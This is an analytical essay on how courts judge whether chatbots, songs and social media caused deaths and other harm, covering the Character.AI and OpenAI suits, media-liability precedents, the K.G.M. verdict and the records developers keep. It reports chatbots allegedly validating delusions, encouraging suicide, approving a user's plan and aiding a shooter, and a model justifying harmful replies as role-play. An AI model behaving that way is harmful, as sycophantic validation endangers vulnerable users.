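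The best known ruling on harm from a chatbot concerns the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, encouraged him to take his life. She sued Google and the company behind the app, Character Technologies. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers only whether they would be enough for a claim.

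*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog that is highly critical of the ruling, quotes the passages closest to causation. The judge wrote that the defendants, by releasing the app, "created a foreseeable risk of harm". This supports a duty of care, but a foreseeable risk may not be what killed a particular boy. On failure to warn, the judge accepted Garcia's allegation that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers. The post questions whether a warning in the app would have reached her, since her son was the user. This objection is fair for a warning in the app, but weaker for a public warning addressed to parents.

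The judge also treated the app as a product only where the claims arose from defects in its design, not from ideas or expressions in it. A jury would have found this distinction hard to apply to causation. One alleged defect was the lack of age checks. An effective check would have kept a 14-year-old out, so the jury could have compared what happened with what would have happened if he had not used Character.AI. If the alleged defect was that the chatbot agreed with him too readily, jurors would have had to separate the effect of that tendency from the effect of the words it produced.

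In January 2026, before the case reached that point, the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the lawsuit, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The companies also agreed to settle related suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Companies settle for many reasons, including to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the agreement is not evidence either way about what caused Sewell's death.

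### The coordinated California cases

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco, where Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431) brings lawsuits against OpenAI from several California courts before one judge. It began in February 2026 with 12 cases, including those of Adam Raine's parents and Allan Brooks. By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December.

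In the latest publicly reported ruling, made in August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). There appears to be no trial date yet, and Swift expects the litigation could last years.

An early dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service, which would take it outside strict product liability, where plaintiffs need not prove carelessness. If the judge agrees, the families can still sue for negligence, which also requires proof of causation. Coordinating the cases saves effort on general causation, because the same experts can testify about what sycophantic replies do to vulnerable people. It saves much less on specific causation, which each plaintiff has to prove from their own log and history.

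The case of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died in April 2026 and whose family is represented by Tech Justice Law, shows what that evidence may look like. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a mentor and introduced dark ideas unprompted. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, his father said that "eudaimonia", a Greek word for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias wrote on the back of a painting that "the flourishing mind suffers in the presence of MAN". The shared vocabulary suggests that the conversations influenced his thinking, but he was also reading about Stoicism, so the words could have come from a book. The count also doesn't show whether Mathias or ChatGPT introduced them.

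His father also said that Mathias "wouldn't have touched it" had he known there was a risk. A failure-to-warn case requires this causal claim, but a grieving parent's prediction is easy to challenge. Evidence of how Mathias had responded to other warnings would strengthen the claim.

In the suicide cases, the families' best causal argument is that the illness and the chatbot together caused the death. California's test allows for several causes, and a user who tells a chatbot about earlier suicidal thoughts makes the danger easier to foresee. The families' weakest point is that they must persuade a jury that someone already at risk would have lived if the chatbot had replied differently. OpenAI presses this point in its reading of Adam Raine's chat log. Its argument is weakest where it treats an existing illness as the cause instead of the chatbot, because jurors can find that both contributed.

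### One man's log and two deaths

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut, after hundreds of hours of conversation with ChatGPT. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and that case is now part of JCCP 5431. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI wanted the federal judge to dismiss or pause that case because the state case covered the same events.

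In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a federal wrongful death suit against OpenAI. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that two questions were "not necessarily coextensive": whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions and violence towards others in a way that caused Adams's death, and whether it encouraged delusions and self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. Seeborg added that the company may have known about one risk and not the other, which matters for the duty to warn. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) makes clear that the ruling decided only whether the federal case could continue, not whether ChatGPT caused either death.

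To prove that ChatGPT contributed to the death of Soelberg's mother, the estates have to show that the conversations led him to see her as an enemy. They allege that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him, which links the replies to a particular victim. His suicide has at least two possible explanations. The same delusions might have led to his death even if he had never attacked her, or he might have killed himself because he had just killed her. In the second case, ChatGPT would be a cause of the suicide only if it was a cause of the killing, and his estate would have to show that the suicide was foreseeable too.

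Comparative fault also differs between the two deaths. OpenAI can ask a jury to assign Soelberg a large share of the responsibility for his own death, but nothing in the allegations suggests that Adams was to blame for hers.

Soelberg's estate alleges that the deaths would not have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. Its complaint describes a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe", and OpenAI could quote this to argue that he would have found support for his delusions elsewhere. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the complaint also mentions a divorce in 2018 and a struggle with alcohol. These problems don't explain why he came to suspect his mother in particular, but ChatGPT's alleged replies about her might. To rely on those replies, the estates need to establish the order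 of the messages, because ChatGPT may have been repeating an accusation that he had already made. The executor's complaint draws on conversations that Soelberg posted on social media, and he may have chosen to post the ones in which ChatGPT agreed with him most.

### The Florida State University shooting

A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and no legal duty to warn of them (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. A survivor filed a separate federal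 suit in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

OpenAI's argument that it could not have known is strongest if the gunman's questions looked harmless individually. A well-designed chatbot would then have answered them too, so a safer design would have changed nothing. The argument is much weaker if he revealed his intentions in the conversation. Foreseeability normally concerns the kind of harm, and a company can foresee that some users will seek help with violence even if it doesn't know which ones. Courts will also have to decide whether a company "knows" what a user typed if only the company's software has processed it.

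The widow's best causal argument may be that she only has to prove her husband would have lived without ChatGPT, not that there would have been no attack. If the advice changed when or where the gunman attacked, it could be a but-for cause of this death even though he would have attacked someone anyway. But a change of time or place might have put her husband in danger only by coincidence, and courts may not treat a coincidence as a proximate cause. Advice that made the attack deadlier would be a better basis for her claim, unless the gunman could easily have found the same information with a search engine.

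The widow's case is harder still if it depends on showing that OpenAI should have warned the police. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Florida's courts need not follow that decision, and OpenAI can argue that it was not the gunman's therapist. Even if the court recognised a duty, the widow would have to show that OpenAI had enough information early enough for the police to stop him.

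## How have courts judged claims that media and apps caused harm?

Families blamed songs, magazines and games for deaths decades before anyone blamed a chatbot. American courts threw out most of these claims, usually without deciding whether the work had contributed to the death. Social media companies have fared worse. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube had harmed a young woman through negligent design.

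### A song, an article, a guidebook and a game

John McCollum, a 19-year-old Californian with a drinking problem, died by suicide in October 1984 after an evening of listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. His parents sued Osbourne and the record company CBS, blaming the song "Suicide Solution" in particular. CBS's lawyers argued that Osbourne was no more responsible for his fans' responses than Shakespeare would be for an audience's reaction to Hamlet's soliloquy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Local News in Brief*. A judge dismissed the suit, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in *McCollum v. CBS, Inc* (1988).

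The appeal court relied mainly on the First Amendment, the guarantee of free speech in the US Constitution. Speech loses this protection as incitement only if the speaker intends it to cause immediate unlawful action and it is likely to do so. The court applied this test to suicide and held that songs recorded years earlier did not meet it. It also held that Osbourne and CBS owed McCollum no duty of care, because they could not reasonably have foreseen his death. McCollum's parents lost even though the court had to treat their factual allegations as true at that stage, so nobody examined whether the song had influenced him.

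In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1987), a 14-year-old boy had died after trying a dangerous sexual practice that the magazine described, and a jury had found for his family. Judge Rubin opened the Fifth Circuit's opinion by writing that the article "prompted" the boy "to commit an act that proved fatal", so Rubin was willing to assume causation. The court still overturned the verdict. The family had won by arguing incitement, but the article had repeatedly warned readers of the danger.

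The causal claim was even simpler in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled for the publisher. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so product liability law didn't apply, and that a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts.

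*James v. Meow Media* (2002) arose from a 1997 school shooting in Kentucky, in which a 14-year-old killed three students. The victims' parents sued the makers of violent video games the shooter had played, along with a film's producers and several websites. The appeals court held that the companies owed the victims no duty, because the shooter's reaction to the games was too unusual to foresee. It also considered that his deliberate crime broke the chain of proximate cause. As in the case of Osbourne's song, the court did not have to decide whether the games had affected him.

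One music case, *Vance v. Judas Priest* (1990), did go to trial on causation. In December 1985, two young men in Nevada made a suicide pact after hours of drinking and listening to Judas Priest. One died that day and the other three years later. Their families alleged that a recording contained the hidden words "do it". Before the trial, Judge Jerry Whitehead ruled that the First Amendment does not protect hidden messages, since a listener can't weigh or reject words he doesn't know he is hearing. The case therefore had to be decided on the facts.

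Whitehead, who sat without a jury, found that the sound was audible but was a chance combination of noises. He also found that no research showed that hidden messages could cause anything as serious as suicide, and that other facts about the men's lives explained what they had done. The families had therefore failed to prove either general or specific causation. The finding about their lives is the least convincing, because a troubled life may also make someone susceptible to a message.

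These rulings are poor evidence about whether media can contribute to a death, since only the court in Whitehead weighed evidence on that question. The other courts worried about how liability would affect everyone else. A musician or publisher addresses millions of people and can't know who will react in an extreme way. If one listener in ten million dies after hearing a song, the musician could have prevented that death only by withholding the song from everyone.

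### Two claims that succeeded

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station with a large teenage audience offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey, who was driving around the city and announcing his next stop on air. Two teenagers racing after him in separate cars forced another driver off the road, and that driver died. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict for the driver's family. The station had urged listeners in real time to do something obviously likely to make them drive dangerously. Causation was also easy to prove, because nobody would have chased the disc jockey without the contest.

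*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned a manual for contract killers. A man who had bought it murdered three people, and the appeals court listed many ways his preparations matched the book's instructions. To get an early ruling on free speech, the publisher conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect such deliberate help and allowed the case to proceed. The publisher settled before a jury could decide whether the man would have carried out the murders without the manual.

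The radio station got roughly the behaviour it had asked for, and the publisher had conceded that it wanted murderers among its customers, so neither case required the court to hold a speaker responsible for an unpredictable reaction. In *McCollum*, the appeal court distinguished the radio contest because Osbourne had not urged anyone to act in real time or interacted with particular listeners.

### The inquest on Molly Russell

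An English coroner can decide how someone died without deciding who should pay, so an inquest avoids most of the obstacles that defeated the American families. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, including about 2,100 about depression, self-harm or suicide. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, recorded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that the content had contributed to her death in a more than minimal way.

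Walker treated the illness and the content as causes that acted together. He also noted that the platforms' algorithms had sent Molly some of the material without her asking, so her depression alone can't explain why she saw so much of it. The 2,100 posts she saved, liked or shared average more than 11 a day, and she must have seen others.

But the inquest had no comparison group. Many depressed teenagers look at similar posts and survive, and nobody can say how Molly would have fared without them. A psychiatrist who reviewed the material told the inquest that it would have affected her and made her feel more hopeless. This was an informed judgement, with the weaknesses described in the section on expert reviewers. "More than minimal" is a low threshold, close to California's test of a substantial factor. Inquests are not allowed to determine civil liability, so Walker's finding didn't entitle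 the family to damages.

### Separating design from content

K.G.M., a young woman whose first name is Kaley, said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending, and courts pick a few as test cases, or bellwethers, to show both sides how juries respond. Hers was the first to reach a jury.

Her lawyers blamed features of the apps rather than the posts she had seen, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. These features included autoplay, which starts the next video by itself, and infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts so the user never reaches the end.

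Suppose Maya, who is 13, opens an app at nine in the evening, and infinite scroll keeps her there until two. She sees 400 posts, 12 of which praise extreme dieting. Over the following months she becomes exhausted and develops an eating disorder. Her exhaustion comes from the hours she spent scrolling, whatever the posts were about. The eating disorder is harder to attribute to either the app's design or its content. The 12 posts may have contributed to it, but she might have seen only two or three of them if the feed had ended at ten.

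The companies argued that harm like Maya's eating disorder comes from content, so Section 230 rules out liability. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court disagreed in *Social Media Cases*, a September 2025 ruling on expert witnesses. She held that a company can be liable if its design was a substantial factor in the harm, even if the harm would not have happened without other people's posts. Her reasoning about causation is sound, because if it took both the endless feed and the posts to make Maya ill, each is a but-for cause.

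The companies also made a good point in a footnote, where they wrote that one expert could not credibly claim that "a blank screen would displace sleep". Infinite scroll keeps people awake only if there is something to look at. But this shows only that the posts were necessary too. A fair test of the design would keep the posts and remove infinite scroll, so that Maya reaches the end of her feed at ten.

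Under Kuhl's approach, jurors must not award damages for harm caused by the publication of the posts. She acknowledged that this "may not be an easy task" but considered it no different in kind from what juries do in other cases, such as that of an employee who becomes depressed after being wrongfully dismissed while going through a divorce. The comparison is imperfect because a divorce and a dismissal can each depress someone separately, whereas Maya encountered the posts through the feed.

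### Which experts may testify?

Before a trial, the judge decides which expert witnesses the jury may hear. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a California judge excludes an expert's opinion if it relies on material that experts may not reasonably rely on, if the material the expert used doesn't support the expert's reasons, or if the opinion is speculative. The judge must evaluate the expert's principles and method, not whether the conclusion is right, and may not choose between competing experts.

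The companies asked Kuhl to exclude all eleven experts who planned to testify for the young plaintiffs on general causation, but she admitted most of them. The companies had objected that nobody could say what had caused a particular plaintiff's illness. She pointed out that that question was for experts on specific causation and for the jury.

She relied heavily on *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024). A railway worker who had breathed diesel exhaust for years died of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer, and his son sued the company. One of the son's experts calculated that such exposure would produce between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers per million people, and concluded that the exhaust had more likely than not been a cause of the lymphoma. The trial judge excluded the expert because no study had linked diesel exhaust to that particular cancer, but the appeal court reversed the decision.

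The appeal court held that an expert does not need a published study that reaches the same conclusion. Researchers may not yet have studied a new danger, and "the first several victims of a new toxic tort" should still be able to have their claims heard. The court added that even good epidemiological studies only identify associations, so somebody always has to judge whether an association is causal. When the evidence is limited, there will be some gap between the data and the expert's opinion, which an opponent can challenge in front of the jury.

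*Garner* makes it easier for experts to testify, but it doesn't make their testimony more convincing. Roughly 2% of American men, or 20,000 in a million, develop non-Hodgkin's lymphoma at some point. Even if all the extra cancers were lymphomas, they would make up at most about one in six of the lymphomas among exposed men. That fraction is only a lower limit on the probability that the exhaust was necessary, but it is far below the more than one half that "more likely than not" requires.

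The companies preferred *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), in which the judge excluded an expert who had concluded that a diabetes drug causes heart failure, and the appeal court upheld the exclusion. The expert relied on one trial, which had unexpectedly found more hospital admissions for heart failure among patients who took the drug. The researchers who ran the trial warned that this might be a false positive because they had tested for many outcomes at once, and the expert admitted that it could have been chance. He also disregarded human observational studies that had found no association, but used animal studies that he wasn't qualified to analyse.

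Under the two cases, an expert may go beyond the existing studies but may not ignore those that contradict her conclusion. An expert in a chatbot case could face the same objection as the expert in *Onglyza*. If she cited the trial in which people became less lonely after giving up AI, she would also have to explain the trial in which an AI companion made no difference to loneliness.

### The Bradford Hill factors

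Several of the experts organised their reasoning around nine factors that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965 for deciding whether a correlation is causal. The table applies them to the claim that chatbots' approving replies can lead to suicide or psychosis.

| Factor | The question it raises | Evidence on chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much higher is the risk with the exposure? | No reliable estimate |
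| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Danish and American hospitals describe similar cases, but neither group measured the risk |
| Specificity | Does the exposure lead to one particular harm? | Weak, since plaintiffs allege suicide, psychosis and killings |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Logs can show this, but many users were already ill |
| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Mixed: belief in conscious AI rose steadily with a chatbot's friendliness, but sadness didn't |
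| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, a model shows how a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a rational user |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit what is known about the harm? | Partly: lost sleep often precedes psychosis, and some users stay up to chat |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Yes for opinions and moods; nobody has tested suicide or psychosis |
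| Analogy | Do similar exposures cause similar harm? | Suicides tend to rise after prominent news reports of a celebrity's suicide |

Hill did not intend experts to decide causation by counting how many of his nine factors are met. Only temporality is strictly necessary, because a cause can't come after its effect. Two competent experts can therefore apply the same factors and disagree. On present evidence, an expert could make a respectable case that chatbots can cause such harm, but could say almost nothing about the strength of the association. Without an estimate of that strength, jurors can't use the calculations of excess risk described earlier.

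Gary Goldfield, one of the experts in the social media litigation, had more evidence to draw on. He reviewed five years of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and then applied the nine factors. He also cited brain scans of young people. Those who frequently checked social media later showed stronger responses in brain areas involved in reward, while those who rarely checked showed the opposite. Goldfield presented this as a gradient, but the same pattern would be expected if the frequent checkers had been developing differently all along. He acknowledged that the research was "still in its infancy" and that journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

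### The companies' criticisms

The companies accused the experts of picking convenient studies, overstating what the data showed, overlooking other explanations and contradicting what they had written before the litigation. Kuhl considered these complaints separately for each expert. In her view, a change of opinion mostly raises a question of bias, which is for the jury to decide. But she excluded Goldfield's opinion that the companies knew or should have known about the risks to children.

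The defendants mainly objected that Goldfield had analysed many harms together and several apps together. They cited a 2023 federal case about the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol), in which the judge excluded experts who had analysed autism, attention-deficit disorder and other conditions together. Kuhl considered that case different because the parents in it sued over only two disorders, while the young social media users alleged a wide range of emotional harm.

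Her answer suits anxiety and depression, which often occur together, but it would be less persuasive for the harms alleged in the chatbot cases. A man who becomes convinced that he has made a mathematical discovery and a girl who takes her own life may both have talked to a sycophantic chatbot, but the chatbot could have contributed to one outcome and not the other. Experts in these cases would be wise to analyse each harm separately. In addition, some of the suits are in federal court, where *Garner* does not govern the admission of expert testimony.

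Kuhl's weakest argument is that the harms come from design rather than content. Many studies found a correlation between social media use and poor mental health without looking at what participants had viewed, and she wrote that this "tends to suggest that the harms are content neutral". But a study that ignored content would show heavy users to be worse off even if harmful posts caused all the harm. If 3% of posts are harmful and everybody sees the same mixture, somebody who scrolls for five hours sees five times as many harmful posts as somebody who scrolls for one. To separate the effects of design and content, researchers would have to vary a feature such as autoplay while keeping the mixture of posts the same.

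The judge had to decide whether the experts' reasoning was good enough for a jury to hear, and the companies could raise the objection when cross-examining them. The objection therefore does not mean that she should have excluded them.

### From the judge to the jury

Meta, Google and TikTok then asked Kuhl to decide K.G.M.'s case without a trial. A judge may do so only if no important fact is in dispute. Kuhl refused in a November ruling, the Los Angeles Superior Court's *P.F., et al. v. Meta Platforms, Inc., et al* (2025). K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction. Kara Bagot, one of the experts, had concluded that such features can cause the kinds of harm K.G.M. described. Google argued that the causation issues were "undeniably complex". Kuhl agreed and considered their complexity a reason to leave them to the jury.

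On the failure to warn, Meta argued that a warning in Instagram's terms of service would have changed nothing because K.G.M. had never read them. Her lawyers meant large, prominent warnings. Her mother testified that she learned of the dangers from a television programme and would never have given her daughter a phone had she known earlier. Like the statement by Mathias Habib's father, this is a parent's prediction made in hindsight. It was enough to create a dispute for the jury, which was all that was required at that stage.

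TikTok and Snap, which makes Snapchat, settled before the five-week trial began. On 25 March 2026, the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)). It awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%. The jury also found that both companies had acted with malice (KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026)). It added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, bringing the total to $6 million (Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026)).

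Jurors don't publish their reasoning, so we can't tell how they separated the effects of the apps' design from those of the posts, or Instagram's effects from YouTube's. They also didn't have to find that K.G.M. would have been healthy without the apps. She said social media had worsened her struggles, and the verdict is compatible with many other causes.

### Rulings and settlements since the verdict

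Google and Meta asked Judge Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and on 9 June she refused. She again rejected their Section 230 argument, noting that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). K.G.M.'s lawyers quote her as finding the evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that Instagram's design was a substantial factor (Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026)). At that stage a judge decides whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict, not whether it was correct.

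Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, and the appeals appear to be pending. The distinction between design and content is an obvious point for them to challenge, because it is a question of law that an appeals court can decide afresh. In a related group of federal cases, an appeals court ruled in August that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give companies immunity from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*.

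No later test case on behalf of an individual seems to have reached a verdict. The next plaintiff, a Florida boy known as R.K.C., settled with Google, TikTok and Snap but dropped his claims against Meta without payment days before jury selection (Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy not destiny*). Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, on behalf of two teenage girls, began in late October. Meta settled with one girl just before jury selection started and with the other girl two days into it (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026)). Snap settled with both soon afterwards (Daily Maverick's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)).

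Public bodies have obtained far larger sums. A Kentucky school district, the first chosen for a federal trial, settled with all four companies for $27 million in total, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants to Pay $27 Million in School Suit Accord*. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion to end a trial in Oakland and settle the claims of 47 states, according to *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026). Claims Journal reports a total of up to $18 billion, for nearly every state and US territory.

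Like the Character.AI settlement, these sums don't measure how strong the causal evidence is. Some states' claims also depend much less on what happened to any one child. In March, for example, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

### When the app writes the words

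The families suing over chatbots may not need to separate design from content to avoid Section 230. That law protects platforms from liability for other people's words, and a chatbot's replies come from the developer's own model. A developer could argue that a reply merely repeated a website, but this would hardly cover message 3,900, in which the chatbot told Tom that his plan made sense. But how far Section 230 protects chatbots is still unsettled.

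The First Amendment is a separate obstacle. In the case brought by Sewell Setzer's mother, the judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. If other courts do protect it, families will have to blame the chatbot's design instead, and separating design from content will be much harder than it was for K.G.M. Instagram could remove infinite scroll without changing any posts, but removing sycophancy from a chatbot changes what it writes. Jurors could not sensibly follow an instruction to consider the sycophancy but ignore the replies. Families could still separate design from content for features such as age checks, daily time limits or notifications that draw users back to the app.

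Foreseeability, however, should be easier to prove than in the older media cases. Osbourne recorded his songs years before McCollum's death and knew nothing about him. The chatbot replied to Tom seconds after he described his plan, and its reply was addressed only to him. This is closer to the radio contest, in which the station urged particular people to act in real time. But the station's staff chose what to broadcast, whereas the chatbot company's employees may never have seen Tom's messages. Tom's parents would also have to show that the chatbot's approval of a plan he already had is comparable to urging him to act.

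The mushroom case could help either side when a chatbot gives false information. A developer could compare itself to the publisher, which had no duty to check the facts. But the court in *Winter* contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product. The parents in the overdose case could argue that a tool that answers a question about two particular substances is more like a chart than an encyclopedia. The chatbot's developer also built the system that wrote the answer, whereas the publisher relied on an independent author.

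Evidence of what reached the user is much better for chatbots than for songs or social media posts. No record could show how a song affected McCollum. The posts that Molly Russell saved or liked show what caught her attention but little of what she thought about it. A conversation log contains both what the chatbot wrote and how the user responded, message by message. Unlike K.G.M., who could tell the jury how the apps had affected her, Tom can't testify, so in a case about a death the log has to take the place of the victim's testimony.

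General causation is harder to study with chatbots, however. Millions of teenagers have used the same infinite scroll, so researchers can compare those who use it more with those who use it less. Long chatbot conversations differ from person to person, so researchers must first decide which replies count as the same exposure, and the earlier sections showed how often readers and software disagree about what counts as endorsing a delusion. A family suing over a chatbot may therefore have better evidence than K.G.M. about what happened to one person, but worse evidence about how chatbots affect people in general.

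The verdict in K.G.M.'s case and Kuhl's rulings don't bind the San Francisco judge handling the lawsuits against OpenAI. He must take account of *Sargon* and *Garner* because they come from higher courts. If the appeal court publishes a decision in the case, its view on how to separate a product's design from its words will also carry authority with him.

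## What must a developer record so that a conversation can be reconstructed?

A family that downloads a conversation gets the messages and usually their times. Most of the other things that shaped the replies are on the developer's servers, and some are lost within seconds unless software saves them. In Tom's case, an investigator would need different records to run message 3,899 again, to establish what Tom saw on his screen, and to find out what the company knew and did.

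### Rerunning a reply

| What to record for each reply | What an investigator can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the model | Whether a safer model would have replied differently from the one Tom used |
| The system prompt | Whether the company's own instructions made the approval more likely |
| The full text the model received, including summaries of older messages | Whether message 3,620 could still influence message 3,900 |
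| Notes from memory and text retrieved from files | Whether the approval stemmed from something outside this conversation |
| Searches and other uses of tools, with their results | Whether a false statement came from the model or from a website |
| Sampling settings and the random seed | How often the system would have approved, and whether a stricter prompt would have changed this particular reply |
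| Any reasoning the model wrote before replying | Whether the system missed the danger or handled it as fiction |

A product name can refer to different models over time. For example, OpenAI lets programmers request "chat-latest", which points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI updated that model on 7 October 2026. If a log contained only this name, nobody could tell which model to use for a rerun unless someone had also kept a dated list of the models it referred to.

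The system prompt can affect a chatbot's outputs as much as the model does. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok caused it to bring up alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). Rerunning those conversations with the same model but the earlier prompt would probably not have reproduced the behavior.

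Developers should also record what they changed between versions. After the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic, OpenAI wrote that its changes involving user feedback, memory and newer data had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator with only the models from before and after the update could show that it made approval more likely, but not whether the memory change was responsible. Tom's parents would need to know that if they sued over the memory feature.

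The reasoning text can suggest which safeguard failed. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning that one Qwen model produced when they gave it real delusional conversations. It often justified the replies as creative writing, metaphor or role-play. If the reasoning behind message 3,900 was similar, better detection of suicidal language might not have helped, but a rule against treating such plans as fiction might have. The reasoning is only a clue, though, because what a model writes doesn't always match how it produced the reply.

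### What the user saw

The text a user sees can differ from the text the model produced. A filter may replace a reply, the app may put a helpline number above it, or the user may stop it halfway through. If the developer stores only the model's output, investigators can't tell what the user saw.

The developer should keep edited messages and discarded replies because they show how hard a user pushed for a particular answer. It should also keep deleted messages, because Tom could have read a reply in April, deleted it and still remembered it in June. If he used the voice feature, a transcript would omit his tone, any crying and the warmth of the voice that answered him. If he sent a photograph, a log entry such as "image uploaded" would omit what the chatbot should have noticed in it.

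The log should record when each message was sent, when the reply appeared and whether the app was open. Otherwise an investigator can't rule out that message 3,900 arrived after Tom had stopped reading. The log should also include the time zone. An entry marked 03:00 in universal time means 8 p.m. in California in June, and a seven-hour mistake could reverse the apparent order of a reply and Tom's preparations.

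### What the company knew and did

Suppose a safety classifier, a program that scores messages for danger, gave message 3,899 a score of 0.93. To judge whether the company could have stepped in, an investigator has to know which version of the classifier produced the score, when it did so, and what score would have triggered an alert. A score that the company calculated after the death with a better classifier doesn't show what anyone could have known in June.

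Other records help to compare what happened with what would have happened if the developer had intervened earlier. The developer should log each warning and whether Tom opened or dismissed it, because a claim about a missing warning depends on how he responded to the ones he got. If an employee reviewed the conversation, the record should include when they did so, what they could see, what they recommended and who made the decision. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege that one team overruled another's recommendations, and such a record could confirm or refute that. The developer should also log suspensions, notices to parents and any new accounts the user opened afterwards, because without them nobody can tell whether an intervention took effect or the user got round it.

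The hardest thing to record is something that should have happened and didn't. If an alert about Tom never reached a reviewer, the review system may contain no record of him. *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. A developer could follow it by having the software write an entry whenever an alert goes unanswered for, say, an hour.

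### Why the same input can produce a different reply

Engineers can make a model's word choices less random by lowering a setting called the temperature. Even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable next word, the same input can produce different replies. In a test described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different replies.

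The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

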